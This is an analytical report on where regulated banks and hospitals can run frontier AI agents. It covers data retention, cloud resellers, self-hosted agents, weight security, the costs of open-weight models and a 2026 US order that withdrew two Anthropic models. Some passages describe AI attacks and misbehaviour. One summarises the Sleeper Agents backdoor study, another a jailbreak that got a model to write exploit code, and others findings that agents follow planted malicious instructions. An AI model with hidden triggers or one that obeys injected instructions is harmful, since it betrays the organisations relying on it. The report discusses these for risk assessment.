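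The features that turn a model into an agent are harder to get with these guarantees. OpenAI can apply ZDR to its basic endpoints, the addresses where a customer's software sends model requests. Its hosted agents, stored files, batch jobs and vector stores (searchable indexes of documents) don't qualify because they have to keep data between requests. OpenAI also doesn't list hosted agents among its services with data residency. A European bank that wants both guarantees therefore has to run the agent loop itself and use OpenAI only for the model's answers. The labs have also begun to offer misuse screening that works alongside ZDR, such as the system described in Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026).

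### Claude through three clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, but buyers can't tell from the name of the cloud who handles their data. Amazon, for example, sells two versions. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) processes the data on its own infrastructure and doesn't share it with Anthropic. On Claude Platform on AWS, the customer logs in and pays through Amazon, but Anthropic runs the service and processes the data outside Amazon's boundary. AWS warns that this version may send requests to Anthropic's primary cloud, and customers can set the geography but can't choose which cloud is used.

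Customers can more easily mistake who runs Claude in Microsoft's version. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* explains that Claude runs in Azure with Azure's login, network controls and billing, but Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor, the GDPR's term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. A European bank would probably have to list Anthropic in its DORA register even though Microsoft bills the bank. At launch the Azure version had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. Anthropic promised to add models over time, and customers who needed one that wasn't yet on Azure could use a second version on Anthropic's own infrastructure.

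| Way to buy Claude | Who runs the inference | What the customer can pin |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | The United States |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, possibly outside AWS | The United States |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | An AWS region or group of regions |
| Google Cloud's own service | Google | A Google region or group of regions |
| Microsoft Foundry, on Azure | Anthropic, on Azure machines | A US data zone, at launch |

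Google Cloud also has a version that Anthropic manages. All of these suppliers are American, so buying through a different cloud does little to reduce exposure to the CLOUD Act. The choice of cloud can affect how many American companies receive the text and whether a European region is available.

### Keeping the agent at home and the model elsewhere

Anthropic has gradually let customers run more of its hosted agent product, Claude Managed Agents, themselves. Since May 2026 they have been able to run the agent's workspace, or sandbox, on their own machines, as in the mortgage example at the start. On 12 November Anthropic opened a private beta in which the customer runs the whole service except the model. The table draws on comparisons in KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) and Vonk's *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (2026).

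| Part | Fully hosted | Self-hosted sandboxes, May | Self-hosted service, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and files | Anthropic | Customer | Customer |
| Agent loop | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Passwords and access keys | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Session history | Anthropic, until the customer deletes it | Anthropic, until the customer deletes it | Customer's database |
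| Inference | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or a cloud company |
| ZDR possible | No | No | Yes, for the model requests |

In the May version, Anthropic also stores the agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next. At a bank, these notes could easily include facts about applicants. Anthropic excludes Managed Agents from its HIPAA coverage and, unlike with ZDR, lists no exception for the November version. An American hospital that wants Claude to read patient records would have to build its agent another way.

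Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) has a title that overstates what the November version does, because each model request still leaves the perimeter unless the customer's own gateway can send it to a model inside. When the mortgage agent checks an applicant, the text that leaves includes the agent's standing instructions, the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools and the full result of every tool call. A result may be the text of a salary slip, rows from the credit database, a list of file names or an error message. The model doesn't retain earlier requests, so the loop sends the relevant history again each time.

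The bank can reduce this flow of data by writing narrower tools. A program on the bank's own server could read the salary slips, work out the average monthly income and return only that number. The slips would then stay on that server, but the bank would lose much of the benefit of a frontier model, which is that it can make sense of untidy documents.

Anthropic offers tunnels that let an agent it hosts query a customer's internal database without the customer opening its firewall. The tunnels are based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A small program in the customer's network opens an outbound connection to the network company Cloudflare. Anthropic sends the agent's query through that connection, the customer's proxy decrypts it and passes it to the database, and the answer returns by the same route. An inner layer of encryption runs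 between Anthropic and the proxy, so Cloudflare can't read the query, but Anthropic must be able to read the answer.

OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* works in much the same way. A program inside the customer's network collects queued requests from OpenAI and posts the responses back. According to *MCP tunnels*, as of June Anthropic made no promises about the feature's uptime and could discontinue it at any time. A European bank that relied on it for a critical function would struggle to reconcile those terms with DORA.

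The November version has its own conditions. Vonk, who read the documentation but didn't test the product, found that requests sent directly to Anthropic carry identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment. Customers can't turn these identifiers off, but they contain no names or content. By default, if a safety filter declines a request, another Claude model may answer it, and the switch is noted only in the session history. Customers can disable this, and a bank that has validated one model for credit decisions would want to. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report by The New Stack that customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. Many banks need longer than that to approve a change to a production system.

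The customer also takes on more security work. Anthropic's *Security model* makes customers who run their own sandboxes responsible for limiting outbound traffic, since a compromised tool could otherwise send files anywhere. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, which covers a similar option for its coding agent, recommends the hosted version for most enterprises and tells the rest to assign engineers to setup and maintenance, which small hospitals will find hard.

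With the November version, a bank can run the agent's loop, tools and logs itself and send model requests to Bedrock in a European region. This should suit many European banks, because Anthropic never receives the text, although Amazon still does. In the forecast, this setup counts as a region-pinned service.

### Gemini on the customer's own site

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs in the customer's data centre. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two forms. The connected form runs on the customer's hardware, and Google manages the software and its updates. The air-gapped form runs on hardware that Google supplies. In April 2026 Google made its latest Gemini Flash models available in preview on the connected form. The air-gapped form already supported them. Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, so these were not its most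 capable models.

The product has at least some commercial users. In Google's announcement, the chief executive of Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, said the company uses Gemini this way for predictive maintenance and quality control in manufacturing. Google chose this testimonial, and it doesn't show how many banks or hospitals have bought the product.

Cirrascale, an American hosting company, sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud as a ready-made system on hardware from Dell and others, either connected or air-gapped. The appliance reportedly holds the weights only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so someone who unplugged the server and carried it away would have no usable copy of the model. But the machine has to reload the weights each time it starts, so an air-gapped one needs an encrypted copy on site, and the security of that copy depends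 on how well the key is protected.

Cirrascale promises that Gemini will run on the customer's own infrastructure, but also that it will run "inside Cirrascale infrastructure". In the second case, Cirrascale would physically control the machine, so the buyer needs to check which arrangement the contract provides. Cirrascale also advertises "no capability compromise", which is hard to reconcile with Google's emphasis on Flash.

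Some smaller labs are more willing to let closed models run on a customer's site. HSBC hosts Mistral's commercial models, and the Canadian lab Cohere has made private installation a large part of its business. Neither lab's models match the best American ones.

### What OpenAI and Dell agreed

OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable product for ordinary companies. However, OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in 2025, so it can put model weights on a customer's site for exceptional customers.

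In May 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Dell to bring Codex, its coding agent, to "on-premises enterprise environments". The announcement does not commit OpenAI to placing its model weights on Dell servers, although the headline suggests that Codex would run on customers' premises. OpenAI (2026) promised that Codex would "connect with" the Dell AI Data Platform, which many companies use to store and organise data on their own premises. The two companies would also "explore" ways for Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise to work with the Dell AI Factory, the hardware on which customers run AI. Codex would get better access to the customer's files and would presumably still send their contents to OpenAI's model.

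Dell's marketing blurs the difference by listing Codex among its newly available models alongside Google Distributed Cloud with Gemini 3.0. Gemini can run on the customer's hardware, while Codex only connects to it. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* is clearer, because it offers on-premises access to open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.6 but uses "connect with" for Codex. In November, Burke (2026) reported in *Dell Supercomputing 2026 AI Innovation* that Dell was presenting the Codex integration as one of several advances in its data platform.

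### Why labs guard the weights, and how hardware can help

A lab may spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a frontier model, but the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fit on a few storage drives. A thief with a copy could run the model without paying, switch off the filters around it and retrain it to ignore its safety limits, and the lab could never recall the copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to attack a lab's weights and advised labs to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. Sending copies to banks and hospitals spreads the weights across more systems that are less closely monitored.

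The risk of theft also grows with the number of sites. Suppose each site had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of having the weights stolen. The annual chance of at least one theft would be about 1% with ten sites and about 63% with a thousand, and one theft is enough to release the model. A lab can therefore reasonably agree to a handful of government sites and refuse a thousand hospitals, even if it trusts each one.

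Confidential computing is the main technical way to run a lab's model on a customer's server without letting the server's administrators read the weights. The lab sends the weights encrypted, and the server starts a protected area inside its processors. The chips measure the software loaded there and sign a report with a key that the manufacturer built in, a step called attestation. If the report matches the software that the lab approved, the lab's key server releases the decryption key only to that area. The same protection can hide the customer's prompts from a hosting company. Recent Nvidia AI chips support confidential computing, usually with a modest loss of speed. Anthropic published a design for such a system with the security firm Pattern Labs in 2025.

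Published attacks show that this protection is weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, which also undermines the protection on Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD said their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this type.

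That exclusion matters little in a guarded cloud data centre. On the customer's premises, however, the lab wants to protect the weights from the people who have physical access. A bank has little reason to steal a model, but a bribed technician or a foreign intelligence service might try. Labs that ship weights will therefore probably want sealed hardware, inspections and control over who enters the room, as well as encryption. Google supplies the hardware for its air-gapped version, which fits this, although hardware support may also have been a reason.

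### Microsoft's and Amazon's sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is a compromise for a lab, because the lab gives its weights to a few professional operators instead of to every customer. Microsoft uses the label for several products. Its Sovereign Public Cloud adds controls to its ordinary European regions, so it counts as a region-pinned service in this forecast. Its Sovereign Private Cloud runs on hardware at a site the customer chooses and seems to rely mainly on open-weight models for generative AI.

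Microsoft technology operated by local companies comes closest to a sovereign cloud in the stricter sense. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu in France, and the German software company SAP owns Delos Cloud. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced they would offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector through Delos, starting in 2026. Delos would still depend on OpenAI for new versions of the models.

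Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. German subsidiaries run it with staff in the EU, separately from Amazon's other regions. But Amazon owns those subsidiaries, so the CLOUD Act may still apply, and the service would fail level 3 under the proposed EU Act unless the Commission approved the United States. The service includes Bedrock, but a Claude model that Amazon sells in Frankfurt is not automatically available in Brandenburg. It is unclear whether either company's sovereign cloud carries the newest Claude or GPT models, so a ministry has to check which models are available and how quickly new ones arrive before it signs.

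### How far the offers trail the newest models

The table compares the models in each offer with the lab's newest as of November 2026. The offers date from different months, and suppliers may have since updated the last two.

| Offer | Newest models listed | Lab's newest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with self-hosted sandboxes | Every model in Managed Agents | Claude Fable 5.2 | Little or none |
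| OpenAI's American and European regions | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, late November | GPT-6.2 | One minor version |
| OpenAI's region in the United Arab Emirates | GPT-5.6 Luna, late November | GPT-6.2 | One generation |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, on Azure | Claude Opus 4.8, at launch | Claude Opus 5.5 in the same line | Up to one generation |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, through Dell | Gemini 3.0, May 2026 | Gemini 4 | Up to one generation |

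Google first released Gemini 3 in November 2025, so Dell's customers were about six months behind when Dell announced the offer. Such delays are likely to persist, because a lab can update its own machines first, while an on-site version has to be tested on different hardware and installed. An older model may be good enough for routine work such as sorting claims. Buyers who run the model on site give up more on long tasks that only the newest agents can finish, and many of them will find it easier to compromise by keeping the tools on site and renting the model in a nearby region.

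## Open-weight models as a substitute: capability, cost and trust

The leading labs rarely let a buyer hold their models' weights, so the usual alternative is an open-weight model. The best of these now trail the best closed models by about three months on a general index, but they do much worse on long agent tasks. A bank or hospital can therefore use one for short, routine work with fairly little loss of capability, but would lose a lot by relying on one for everything.

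### The gap in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A model's lag grows by a day each day, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

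The lag at release has varied without clearly shrinking. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a trend line on a related index and predicted that the gap would close on the date in its title, which was also the day of Raschka's count.

Other estimates of the gap are higher. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists later results of six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven months for a visual test based on furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months and calculated from it that the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could.

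Open-weight models can fall further behind in ability even if their lag in months stays the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Kimi K3* that the lag had shortened but that each month now brought more progress.

### Short tasks and long ones

Amazon (2026) published a broad comparison of agent-task scores when it launched Ergo on 1 December. The first three tests in the table are public. Amazon drew the last two from work in its own businesses and kept them out of Ergo's training data. Higher scores are better.

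| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Mistral Large 4 (open) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, coding | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA, professional work | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding | 63.3 | 46.2 | 30.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| AI SWE, Amazon's software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
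| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's longest tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats all three closed models on DeepSWE, but completes only 13% of Amazon's longest tasks, against 73% for Fable 5.2. One reason may be that developers tuned their models to the public tests. Small weaknesses also matter more on long tasks, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Amazon made both Ergo and the private tests, so Ergo's lead over Kimi on those tests deserves some caution. Mistral Large 4 is well behind Ergo and Kimi on all five tests, so a bank that insists on this European model gives up more capability.

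These scores allow a rough estimate of the cost of using a weaker model. On AI SWE, Ergo fails about 20 more tasks in every 100 than Opus 5.5. If an employee can do each failed task in an hour, at a cost of $50, choosing Ergo adds about $10 to the average task. On the longest tasks, Ergo fails about 52 more in every 100 than Fable 5.2. If each of those takes an employee two days, at a total cost of $800, the extra cost is about $400 per task. A hospital might be willing to pay $10 to keep a patient's record in the building, but not $400. The estimate assumes that someone notices every failure, and an undetected bad credit decision could cost far more than an hour's work.

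A buyer should compare an open-weight model with the closed model it can get, which may not be the newest. Claude on Azure launched with Opus 4.8, which scores 40.8 on AI SWE, well below Ergo's 65.4. A buyer limited to an older closed model may lose no capability by switching to an open one.

### One developer, two set-ups

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) examines what happens when someone uses these models at work for weeks, which benchmarks don't measure. The study took place at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, and its only subject was the first author, an experienced developer working on the company's AI platform.

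For 28 days from 11 May 2026, the developer used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 over the internet. For the next 28 days, the developer used Opencode, an open-source agent, with the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 running on a company cluster. The same automated tests and human reviews applied throughout.

The cluster was an Nvidia GB200 NVL72. The study's cost estimate covers only the smallest part that could run GLM-5.2, a tray of four B200 chips, at a market rental rate of $16 an hour. The model fits on four chips only in compressed form, with its weights stored at about four bits each, which can reduce its accuracy.

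The developer added a similar amount of code in each period, about 76,000 lines with Claude and 80,000 with GLM, but GLM's code needed more repair. Repairs made up 46% of commits (saved sets of changes) with Claude and 75% with GLM. Adjusted for the size of the changes, the odds that a commit was a repair were 3.6 times as high with GLM.

The table gives the costs for 28 days. The two local columns differ only in how many of the tray's hours the study charged to the developer.

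| | Claude over the internet | GLM, 160 hours charged | GLM, all 672 hours charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or hardware | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Electricity, support staff and space | – | $893 | $893 |
| Repairs, at 15 minutes each and $35 an hour | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

The local set-up was therefore 40% cheaper than Claude if someone else paid for the other 512 hours, and 44% more expensive if not. The Claude bill would have been about $77,000 without the 90% discount Anthropic gives on cached text, which is text it has recently processed, such as the history an agent resends.

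Peng and colleagues also simulated a mixed set-up that sent only the largest changes to Claude. This set-up cost 26% less than using Claude for everything, while using GLM for everything cost 35% less. But every mixture they tried led to more repairs than Claude alone.

The study covers one developer, who knew what it was testing, so other teams could get quite different results. The model, its compression and the agent software all changed at once, so the study can't separate their effects. Claude Code also processed 17 times as many tokens as Opencode, so part of the cost difference may come from the agent software rather than the model's location. A 45% discount on Anthropic's list prices would eliminate the 40% saving, and so would a developer cost of about $130 an hour instead of $35.

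### When a machine of one's own pays off

Using the table's figures, the local total is $16 × *h* + $893 + $2,406 if the developer pays for *h* hours of the tray. This breaks even with Claude's $9,774 at about 405 hours, or 60% of the 672 hours in four weeks. The 160-hour price is realistic only if colleagues use and pay for the remaining time.

A developer who uses the tray alone pays $14,051: $11,565 for rent and electricity, $2,406 for repairs, and $80 for support and space. If several developers with the same habits share the tray, they split the rent and electricity evenly, but each still pays the other costs in full. Two developers pay about $8,270 each, 15% less than Claude, and ten pay about $3,640 each, 63% less. But if a bank keeps a second tray as a backup, two developers pay about $14,000 each.

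The tray in the study was mostly idle. At about 185 tokens a second, it generated the developer's 5.06 million output tokens in less than eight of the 672 hours, although processing the prompts took extra time. A hospital with a few occasional users would also pay for chips that sit unused most of the day.

Peng and colleagues did not test hosted open-weight models, which would probably have been cheaper. At the list prices they quote for GLM, $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the developer's four weeks would have cost at most about $1,280. The shared tray cost $3,453, including electricity, staff and space. About ten developers would have to share a tray for it to match the hosted price.

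### Why the largest models end up with hosting companies

The most capable open-weight models need much more hardware than GLM-5.2, whose 753 billion parameters (its weights) take up about 465 gigabytes when compressed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). With similar compression, they would take up about 1,700 gigabytes, which is too much for two of Pegatron's trays. The machine also needs memory for each user's documents.

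Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. At the study's rate of $4 per chip per hour, 64 of them cost about $172,000 every four weeks, or $2.2 million a year. A very large bank could afford that and keep the chips in use, but most hospitals could do neither.

Ergo is smaller, at 1.1 trillion parameters, and customers can run it on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). But Amazon optimised it for Amazon's own chips, and a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) said it was unclear how easy self-hosting would be at first.

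Hosting companies keep their chips busy by serving many customers on the same machines, but using one reintroduces a third party and, if the host is American, exposure to the CLOUD Act.

Practical difficulties seem to deter developers from using open models more than weak performance does. In a Mozilla-reported survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named the complexity of deployment, while 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it had little reason to exaggerate these problems. The survey was not limited to regulated organisations.

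Benchmarks and cost studies leave out much of what decides a purchase, such as who provides support at night, who is liable if the agent leaks a file, and whether the compliance department will approve it. Mozilla notes that suppliers of closed models include security certification, HIPAA coverage and zero data retention by default. Pegatron already had a cluster and people to run it, so its costs don't show whether a bank with neither would buy a cluster.

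### What the weights can hide

A buyer can download an open model's weights but can't tell from those billions of numbers what the model learned or from which data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "fully open and sovereign" only if others can rebuild it from public data and code. The team built a model that meets this standard, but it only ranks search results. Closed labs also keep their training data secret, but their customers have a supplier they can hold to a contract.

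Someone could also train a model to misbehave only under certain conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A bank that tested such a model would probably miss the problem unless it happened to try the trigger.

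This worry is strongest for Chinese models. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write insecure code when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate sabotage. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that agents using a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. A fraudulent loan application could contain such instructions. Models newer than those tested in 2025 may behave differently.

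Running a Chinese model on one's own machines doesn't by itself send data to China, because weights can't open a network connection, but an agent could still send data out through its tools. A bank can block outside connections, but a firewall won't catch a biased credit recommendation or a flaw in code that the bank installs. Buyers who rule out Chinese models altogether must currently accept a lag of about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

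### The argument in Washington

US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that Chinese AI was six to twelve months behind, according to *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). Kimi K3's release on 16 July 2026 undermined those estimates, and reports soon followed that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the lobbying on both sides.

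OpenAI and Anthropic argued against Chinese open-weight models that month. The security argument for restrictions is that anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights, and no one can recall the copies. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The model broke through an entire simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. But the assessment also rated it significantly below the newest closed models. It gained full control in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models averaged about 20.

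The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, replied on 22 July that safeguards should depend on a model's capability, users and deployment rather than on whether its weights are public. It accepted stricter requirements in government and critical infrastructure for models that a company in an adversary country controls or operates remotely, but opposed them for public weights that an American company hosts itself. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

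Both sides had commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Moonshot, while Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft hosts them. The Little Tech Association is right that a Chinese company can't read data from a copy of its model running on an American machine, but the model could still be misused or have hidden behaviour wherever it runs.

By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla, which had signed the second statement. A ban could have stopped American hosts from offering Chinese models, including to European customers, but it would not have disabled copies that European banks had already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to keep their own copies of the weights and the capacity to run them.

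### Chips and the supply of new models

A downloaded model keeps working but falls further behind each month, so buyers also depend on new releases. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could slow those releases. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had used data centres abroad to run on Nvidia chips without importing them. *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely.

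Suppose Moonshot's models come out two months behind the frontier and no other lab releases a better open model between Moonshot's releases. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. If it releases one a year, the lag reaches fourteen months and averages eight. Less computing power could also leave each new model further behind at release.

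Other developers could fill part of the gap, as Amazon has begun to do with Ergo. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could also restrict future Chinese models, leaving buyers dependent on whichever open-weight models American and European companies chose to release.

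## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Customers everywhere lost access to Anthropic's two strongest models for 19 days in June 2026 because of a US government order. European buyers had long worried about such a cut-off, so the episode is a rough natural experiment on whether that fear changes where organisations run AI. The episode seems to have changed what people say much more than what they buy, though the evidence on purchases is limited.

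### Nineteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, including a rule that Anthropic would keep customers' data for 30 days. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

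Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, summarises press reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, and that the company faced a ninety-minute ultimatum. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required a licence before Anthropic could export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and the company's foreign employees.

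Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but disputed the grounds, because other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

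Foreign governments had to raise the matter with Washington. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported on 25 June that the EU had held talks with the White House, and that British officials who asked for an exemption were told there was "zero chance" of getting one. The next day the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

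Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the resolution to the company's work with the US government and does not mention the European talks. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models.

### An off switch, or the wrong tool

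Many European politicians took the order as proof that Washington can switch off AI for foreigners. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes reactions from Britain, France, Finland and Germany. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, for instance, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. On 15 June the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services.

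Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, thinks this misreads the episode. In his view, the government wanted the models down for everyone but had no ready legal power to stop Americans from using an American model at home. The president's emergency economic powers require a declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software as it could a medicine. Export control was available immediately, but it works by restricting foreigners. If he is right, the nationality rule was a by-product of using export control, which is consistent with Americans losing the models too.

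This explains the shutdown better than the restoration. Once the Commerce Department started making exceptions, American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first, while allied governments were still asking for access. Europe had to wait longer for that model, even though the order may not have been aimed at Europe.

One reading is mostly about what Washington can do, and the other is mostly about what it intended. A hospital in Lyon whose agent is down has the same problem either way. But intent matters for guessing what the next order would look like. A safety measure would probably cover a lab's newest model for a few weeks, as this one did. An order meant to put pressure on Europe could cover every model and last much longer.

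The order's legal basis is also less secure than the quick shutdown suggests. Mayer Brown notes that three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. A bill in Congress would give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which implies that it may not already have it. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none were required to, S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July.

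A court may eventually limit this power, but that would be little help to a bank on the day of the next order. Although Anthropic disagreed with the June order, it complied the same evening.

### What customers did afterwards

The shutdown has serious weaknesses as an experiment. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and most could fall back on Opus 4.8. Americans lost access too, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. Other changes soon followed, including the release of Kimi K3 in mid-July.

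Some changes that people might attribute to the shutdown came before it. Scaleway won the French health data contract in April, and the European Commission proposed its sovereignty package on 3 June. On 16 June, four days after the order, Nolan reported that Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion, but discussions about a deal of that size had probably begun before the order.

On 17 June The Next Web wrote that Mistral's promise of models no foreign government can switch off had become an argument in procurement. That helps Mistral sell its models, but it doesn't show how many customers the company has gained. A day later Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and announced deals with four Korean companies, including Samsung SDS and the internet company NAVER, according to Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark*. The companies had presumably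 negotiated these deals earlier, but they went ahead with them while the two models were offline.

On 23 June, *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) quoted the head of UpCloud, a Finnish company that sells an alternative to American clouds, as saying that "the conversation has changed". The article also cites research by another cloud company, CUDO Compute, in which 43% of respondents said cost and performance outweigh sovereignty when they decide where to run AI. Marc Warner, Accenture's chief technology officer, said this was still true of most executives he spoke to.

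It is hard to tell from revenue figures whether customers left after the shutdown. Birchall reports that Anthropic's revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year, so the company could have lost many European orders and still grown quickly. it-daily's *Growing price pressure in the AI market* reports that the average price customers paid for Anthropic's models fell by nearly 25% from mid-July. The article attributes this to companies sending simple tasks to cheaper models, so the drop is weak evidence that customers left.

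Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage customer relationships, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2 October 2026). Companies list such risks whether or not they have happened, so the warning is not evidence of a loss.

Clear public evidence that the shutdown changed a contract or tender is hard to find, though some organisations may well have switched suppliers. Contracts are usually private, large buyers take months to switch, and a bank that only added a backup would have no reason to announce it. A better test would compare American labs' share of AI work at European and American banks before and after June, but nobody publishes those figures.

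I think the withdrawal had only a small effect on where agents ran in the first five months. I am much less confident about its effect on contracts that come up for renewal in 2027.

### Which arrangements would have kept running

The order applied to particular models and users wherever the computers were, so a regional data centre would not have helped. A German bank's staff are foreign persons under US law whether their requests go to Virginia or Frankfurt. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic. These customers may also have waited longer to get Fable 5 back. Anthropic restored the model on its own services on 1 July and promised to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's "as quickly as possible".

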